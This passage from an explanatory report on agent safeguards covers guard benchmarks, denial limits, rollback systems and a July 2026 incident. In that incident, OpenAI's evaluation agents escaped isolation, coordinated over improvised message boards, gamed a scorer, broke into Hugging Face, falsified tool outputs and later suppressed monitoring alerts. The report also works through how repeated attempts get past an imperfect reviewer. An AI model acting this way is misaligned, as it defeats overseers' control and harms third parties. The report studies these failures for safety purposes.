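The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each score counts. If all three weights are 1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, *S* is 0.76, so several weak signs combine into a strong one. DreamGuard blocks the action if *H* reaches one threshold, holds it if *S* reaches another, and otherwise lets it run.

A DreamGuard check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, while the slowest of the other systems, which use a language model to reason about each action, take 5 to 19 seconds. On the *SafetyDrift* benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, on average 3.6 steps ahead.

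That result comes from the benchmark Lin and colleagues used to train the system, though they tested it on separate trajectories. The test set also seems tiny. The published detection and false-alert rates for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe trajectories and 26 early interventions. The 95% interval for 26 out of 27 is about 82% to 99%.

DreamGuard also intervenes earlier than its training would suggest. The training targets mark risk only in the last three steps before the harm, but the average intervention came 3.6 steps before it. DreamGuard may have partly learned to recognise risky types of task. In the 357 sessions that Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps if the task involved communication, but less than a 5% chance if the task was technical. A guard that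 recognised an email task could therefore predict much of the risk without following the individual steps.

DreamGuard did worse on three benchmarks that it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% |

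On ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first harmful step in only 34.8% of unsafe trajectories. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because harm in these three benchmarks often comes from a single action with little build-up. But a company whose agents resembled those in AgentDojo would see almost a third of its harmless sessions interrupted, at least until it recalibrated the thresholds on its own data.

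DreamGuard needs its running summary of the session's history to tell most harmless sessions from dangerous ones. A version without the summary judged each step using only the task, the latest result and the proposed action. On ASSE-Security, that version flagged every unsafe trajectory, but it also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones, compared with 9.8% for the full system.

Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent on 100 simulated cases. Adding DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe cases that ended safely from 9 to 35 of 48, while the number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 49 to 47 of 52. With the best rival guard, the agent completed just as many harmless tasks as with DreamGuard, and 32 unsafe cases ended safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard.

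### Does catching attempts solve the problem?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits OpenAI with pausing its long-running model and publishing a candid account, but objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and do little to remove its inclination to try. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause, and thinks the model put finishing its task ahead of following the user's instructions. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that is plausibly aligned, but not as a long-term way to manage one that keeps trying to escape its limits.

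The objection matters because any monitor that misses some harmful attempts will miss more of them as attempts increase. If a more persistent successor tried ten times as often, about ten times as many attempts would get through, even if the monitor caught the same share. A more capable model might also make attempts that are harder to recognise.

OpenAI argues for layers of protection because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its July account therefore recommends that a company give a few people access first, watch closely and be ready to pause. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, applies different protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial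 audits because each has gaps.

The July case supports OpenAI's argument for limited access, because the tests had missed the behaviour and a wider release would have exposed many more systems to it. The case doesn't address Mowshowitz's main point, though. OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions for longer, which should reduce how often it attempts misaligned actions. But the replay results OpenAI published measure how many of these actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model still attempted them.

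Mowshowitz suggests that if such attempts are frequent, it may be right to treat the training run as a failure and start again, though he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. Training the existing model against the monitor's alerts would be cheaper, but it could teach the model to avoid detection while it kept overreaching. A drop in alerts would then not show that the model was making fewer attempts.

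## How is an action corrected after it is blocked or after it has run?

A blocked action has done no damage, so the agent only needs another way to finish its task. An action that has already run is harder to correct because someone has to repair its effects, and some can't be repaired.

### What a blocked agent receives

In auto mode, the agent receives a denial instead of the command's output. The denial includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. OpenAI's Codex similarly passes the reviewer's rationale to the agent, with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

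Suppose the reviewer blocks an agent from deleting a folder of old test results because the user never mentioned that folder. The agent could compress the folder to save space, or list its contents and ask whether to delete them.

In OpenAI's small snapshot, four of seven denials led to a safer route and three led to a question for the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that across OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, but they don't explain how they judged which solutions were acceptable.

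False blocks are tolerable because the agent can try again. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, a session that sends 500 harmless actions to the reviewer has about an 87% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. With retries allowed, the same session needs only about two on average.

Codex users can also approve one denied action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The approval covers only that exact action. This guards against the error behind many of auto mode's misses, in which the reviewer treated earlier consent as covering something new.

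### Why denials have a limit

An agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions will probably get one past an imperfect reviewer. At auto mode's 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.83ⁿ, which is 43% for three attempts, 61% for five and 98% for twenty.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figures could be lower or higher. The same command will usually get the same verdict, so repeating it helps the agent less than the formula suggests. But an agent that is told why it was denied can change its next attempt. The denial has worked if the change makes the action safer, but a change that only makes the action look safer may raise its chance of passing above 17%.

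Both products therefore stop an agent after repeated denials:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens then | Claude Code returns to manual approval | Codex warns the user and interrupts the turn |

When Claude Code runs from a script, there may be nobody to ask, so Anthropic has it end the process instead.

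The limit of three denials in a row stops an agent that keeps trying one forbidden action. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets that count, so the second limit is needed to stop an agent whose denials are mixed in with permitted actions.

A fixed limit on total denials works poorly in long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would collect 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions, which would end an unattended run. Codex's moving window avoids this by dropping old denials, but it also keeps correct denials from adding up when they are spread thinly over a long turn.

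Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken. Stopping it partway through a task can also create errors that need correcting. For example, an agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both.

### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by what it would take to correct them. The examples in this table are illustrative.

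| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a log | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Making a booking that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
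| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy is enough | Sending a customer list to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the latest data.

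Disclosure of data doesn't meet the third condition, and restoring a backup can't undo it. A company can replace a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but it can't change its customers' names and addresses.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible is much lower because Anthropic counted actions rather than tools, and agents use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones.

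The ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were higher. Rating is difficult partly because the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a rich editor, which allows formatting.

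### One correction, step by step

Suppose an online shop has overcharged 200 customers €4 each for delivery. It asks an agent to correct the orders, refund the customers and email them.

1. **Dry run.** The agent asks the database what its update would change, without changing anything. The answer is 2,000 orders, because the agent forgot to restrict the dates. It corrects the command.
2. **Snapshot.** The program that runs the agent saves the 200 orders as they are now, in a place where the agent can't change or delete them.
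3. **Staged execution.** The agent makes its changes to a copy of the orders. The refunds and emails wait in a queue.
4. **Commit.** An automatic check confirms that the agent has changed 200 orders and queued €800 in refunds. The program then updates the real orders and releases the queue.
5. **Rollback.** The next day, an employee discovers that 30 of the customers had chosen express delivery and owed the €4 after all. The program restores the saved delivery charge on those 30 orders, but only where nobody has changed it since.
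6. **Compensation.** The refunds and emails have already gone out. The shop can charge the 30 customers again or accept a loss of €120, and it can send them a correction. It can't make them unread the first email.

The dry run caught the error in step 1 because the number of orders was obviously wrong. Neither the dry run nor the check in step 4 could catch the error about express delivery, because the number of orders was 200, as expected.

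For files, version control can replace the snapshot. Coding agents' own checkpoints cover less. Anthropic lists several things its file checkpoints don't undo, including changes made by shell commands, changes to remote files, and the creation, moving or deletion of folders. Each checkpoint also belongs to a single session.

### Systems that build in undo

Undo is still rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems.

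In *GoEX*, an early proposal, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code beforehand, so an agent should act first and let the user undo the result. GoEX offers two ways to undo an action. In the first, a language model writes an undo command to match each action, and GoEX can test the pair on a small mock database or a copy of the files. In the second, GoEX uses version control for files or, for databases, a transaction that keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them. The second gives a firmer guarantee, but an open transaction can make other users of the database wait. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits the agent's access instead. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often undo succeeds.

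Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on agents that repair cloud services. One agent plans and carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, and STRATUS records the system's state before it starts. STRATUS then compares the fault's severity before and after the repair. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. STRATUS keeps the repair unless severity has risen, in which case an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

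In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. STRATUS allows the temporary rise because many repairs involve switching something off for a while. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version of the software and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, where severity was 15.

Checking severity alone wouldn't protect data, since deleting an old backup might not trigger an alert. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The paper acknowledges that the system's rules may not recognise every destructive command.

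With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%). A version that made only one attempt solved 2, and a version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved 3. The test was small, but these results suggest that retrying helps mainly when the agent first undoes its failed attempts. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, partly by restarting components, which cleared the simulated faults but might not clear real ones.

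*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays an agent's effects until they can be checked. The agent works on a shadow copy of its files, and messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end of the task, it checks everything together and commits or discards it all. In the previous section's invoice example, the message to the contractor would still be in the outbox when Cordon found that its attachment came from the customer table.

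Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its own benchmark before any harmful effect took place, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The same team built the system, the workflows and the stand-ins, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon handles the risks it was designed for. Rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work afterwards in all 15 checks.

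Holding actions back works less well when the agent needs a reply. An agent can keep editing a shadow copy because it can read its own changes there, but it can't negotiate with a supplier if its messages stay in an outbox until the task ends. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record of the message for whoever has to compensate for its effects.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, blocking any proposed change unless it first finds a good enough way to undo it. Experts specify in advance which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and give each undo step a score between 0 and 1. A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step, and must score at least 0.80 for the change to run. For instance, POLAR could allow a booking if cancelling it would lose 10% of its value, which could give a score of 0.90, but not if cancelling would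 lose 30%.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service in three industries. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. It raised the score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 0.291 to 0.473 on airline tasks, but lowered that of the stronger gpt-oss-120B from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Customers often request actions that are hard to reverse, and a capable agent may lose more from having correct actions blocked than it gains from having mistakes blocked. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

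After a rollback, an agent also needs a record of what went wrong, or it may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a rollback itself. The agent must give a reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what failed.

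### When rollback fails or destroys other people's work

A backup is useless if the action that destroys the data can also destroy the backup. PocketOS's recent backups were in the volume that its agent deleted. Recovery records can have the same weakness. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes an agent program, DeepSeek Harness, that kept its session log in the same process as the agent. In the paper's test, the program lost every session in which the researchers introduced a fault. It is safer to store copies under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, and to test that the copies can be restored.

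A good backup can still do damage if other people have built on the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
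| Merge the versions | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file. The first method would pass a test that only checked whether the file matched its original state, so a rollback test also has to check that later work survives.

In databases and code histories too, undoing the agent's action could remove someone else's later work. When the agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table also deleted the row. In a code project, a colleague had saved a change after the agent's. The command meant to undo the agent's change went back one step, so it removed the colleague's change from the branch's history and kept the agent's. Checking that the agent's change was still the latest one prevented this.

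Reversing an action is harder when several agents share a system. STRATUS avoids conflicts by letting only one of its agents make changes at a time, which would be slow for a large group. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every file system, database and web service would record alongside the task's changes. Software could then reverse one task's changes without touching another's, restoring a saved version where the system keeps one and using a compensating action where it doesn't. The paper leaves open whether to reverse a whole task or only part of it, and when to let the agent repair its mistake instead.

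## How do organisations respond to a serious agent incident?

A rollback can repair one agent's mistake, but when hundreds of agents have left their test environment and entered another company's systems, people also have to decide who may stop the work, whom to tell and when it is safe to restart. Security teams usually divide the response into steps: detecting the problem, deciding how serious it is, containing it, preserving the evidence, notifying those affected, investigating the cause and restoring normal work.

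In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline and apart from each other found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had permission to attack only the test's targets.

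### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The first warning came in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

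OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One possible reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so a responder who sees an agent probing a network has to work out whether it is attacking its assigned target or something else.

The package service then failed under the agents' heavy use, and on 5 July another alert led responders to investigate. They found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June.

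They had therefore repaired a compromised server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers that OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have" done so.

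### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorted through the company's security data and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

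Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, so they used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. They began with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours work they would have expected to take days. The company now recommends that others choose and test such a model before they need one.

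Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face eventually found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

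### From OpenAI's alert to the last shutdown

The times in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual use of internal accounts |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders remove accounts and credentials, and link the runs to Hugging Face |
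| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family and locked the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version |

**Detection** depended on a conventional security tool. OpenAI's monitors that read models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

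**The decision to stop** took more than five and a half hours. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent waiting for someone to look at the alert and how much was spent investigating it. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, when a company has fewer people at work while its agents run as usual.

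**Containment** required more than ending the runs, because on 19 July agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Responders also blocked the evaluation, cut off outbound network access and began to rebuild the affected cluster.

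The late discovery on 29 July shows that even shutting down a model family is difficult. OpenAI had to find every running copy before it could do this, and its first report that it had succeeded was wrong. It is now building tools to halt evaluations by agent, task or type of work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred researchers from using it.

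**Preserving evidence** connected the two investigations. Responders kept files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been cancelled. If responders had deleted the files, the two companies might have spent longer investigating the same attack separately.

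OpenAI **notified** Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. But by then a week had passed since the main intrusion ended, and Hugging Face had spent part of that week looking for an unknown attacker. OpenAI also had other parties to contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service.

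OpenAI handled **restoration** differently after the July shutdown than it had the first time. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, and didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

### What the independent investigators found

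OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Both safety non-profits also examined OpenAI's monitoring system. The three visitors spent six days at the company and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

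Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The finding suggests a remedy beyond better network security, which is to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training.

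The two investigations differ on how reliable the records were. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the agents' observed attempts to manipulate the record of their actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified the output of some tool calls. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler cases. The two findings may concern different logs, but neither report explains the difference. Investigators of future incidents will want a record made outside any system that the agents can reach.

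Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge the limits of their investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do most of the reading, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also couldn't question the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented experiments that might have explained its behaviour.

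OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the study would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much security damage occurred, or how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. The study also excluded the events of May and those after 13 July. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did, but depend largely on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings and the response.

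OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants more access, including the ability for investigators to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough studies, it suggests removing parts of the data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

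### Who can stop a run, and how fast

OpenAI already had a written procedure for critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on detection, investigation and external reporting. But agents behaving strangely during a test don't clearly count as either a "security" or a "safety" problem, and the July response suffered because different teams had different parts of the information.

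In August the company announced four changes:

- **Severity triggers.** A list of behaviours will determine when staff must escalate a concern and what response each level requires. It includes attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security.
- **Round-the-clock paging.** Monitors that read agents' reasoning notify researchers and security staff, with a target of 30 minutes after the monitor finds something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
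- **A default pause.** Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false.
- **Named decision rights.** The procedure will specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

Paging and the default pause were in use by late August, while OpenAI was still developing the severity triggers and decision rights.

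The default pause is the most important change because responders must now justify letting a run continue, rather than justify pausing it. On 27 June responders confirmed that the alert was genuine but let the run continue. The new rule would have expected them to pause it, two weeks before the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, if someone had been paged at once, the deadline would have been about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

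Both examples assume someone would have put the alert in the most severe class. The behaviour in June matches two of the planned triggers, but the rule would have made no difference if staff had rated that behaviour as ordinary misconduct in a hacking test.

Pausing by default also interrupts some runs unnecessarily. Suppose a company gets ten severe alerts in a month, of which nine are false, and staff can disprove six of the nine within half an hour. They would then pause four runs, three of them unnecessarily. This is tolerable for an evaluation that can restart the next day but more expensive for a large training run, and the people responsible for that run would have a reason to argue for lower severity ratings.

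If the monitor and the staff each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep working for an hour after the monitor first finds a problem. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but false alarms would stop work before anyone checked them.

### Would today's safeguards have stopped it?

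OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran preliminary experiments with Auto-review, the reviewing model in Codex, on records from the incident. OpenAI says Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of either estimate. The company had improved its monitors with hindsight, as it had before replaying its long-running model's failures. It doesn't say how many runs it used to test Auto-review or how often Auto-review wrongly blocks actions.

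An early page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the page it now says it would get, and responders identified the message board, but the breach still happened. The estimate about monitoring therefore depends on the new pause rule as well as the monitor.

The monitoring may also be less dependable than the estimate implies. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

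### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about safety and endangered people by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

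The missed warnings are central to the case. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The count also depends on what the state means by losing control, which could range from opening a forbidden web page to breaking into another company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards.

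California is seeking a fine of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and binding orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. The fines would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a very large number of violations. An order about testing could matter much more, because OpenAI can currently rewrite its incident rules at any time.

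OpenAI has begun to disclose more incidents voluntarily. In early September, outside researchers reported that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged that it hadn't made the episode public. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that later that month the company introduced a disclosure framework and published the first six reports under it. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident to disclose.

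### What companies have to report

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The report must give the date of the incident, a short, plain description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

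The public doesn't get to read incident reports filed under California's frontier model law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

California's AI law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

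The second reason is debatable. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Within that category, it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that its agents tried to fool an automatic scorer and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

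The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. They are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to the authorities, not to the public.

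The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline may have applied, at least to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it. It is less clear how the Act treats a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. KQED reports that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The wiki episode fits none of the EU categories well, because it caused no security breach or measurable harm.

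Public databases, by contrast, are open to all readers, but no one is required to report to them. The AI Incident Database's editors compiled its entry on the Hugging Face attack from 12 published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news and uses AI to classify them. One of its entries, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), concerns ordinary overreach like that suffered by PocketOS.

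The next table applies these rules to three kinds of event. The legal entries are interpretations, since no regulator or court has published a decision on such cases.

| Event | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Recorded |
| An agent deletes a company's production database | Not reportable, unless people are hurt or the damage is catastrophic | Reportable only if the harm to property or another protected interest is serious | Recorded if the news covers it |
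| A safeguard blocks the same deletion | Not reportable | Not reportable | Almost never recorded |

Both laws place the duty to report on the company that develops the model. A small business whose data is destroyed by an agent has no such duty under either law, and the developer may never learn of the loss. But if the data included personal data covered by the EU's data protection law, its accidental destruction can count as a breach that the business must report to a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

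Blocked attempts are the least publicly documented. The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so it could include a near miss, but only after a news outlet had reported it. In practice, the public learns about blocked actions when a company chooses to publish them, as Anthropic did with the three cases from its own staff.
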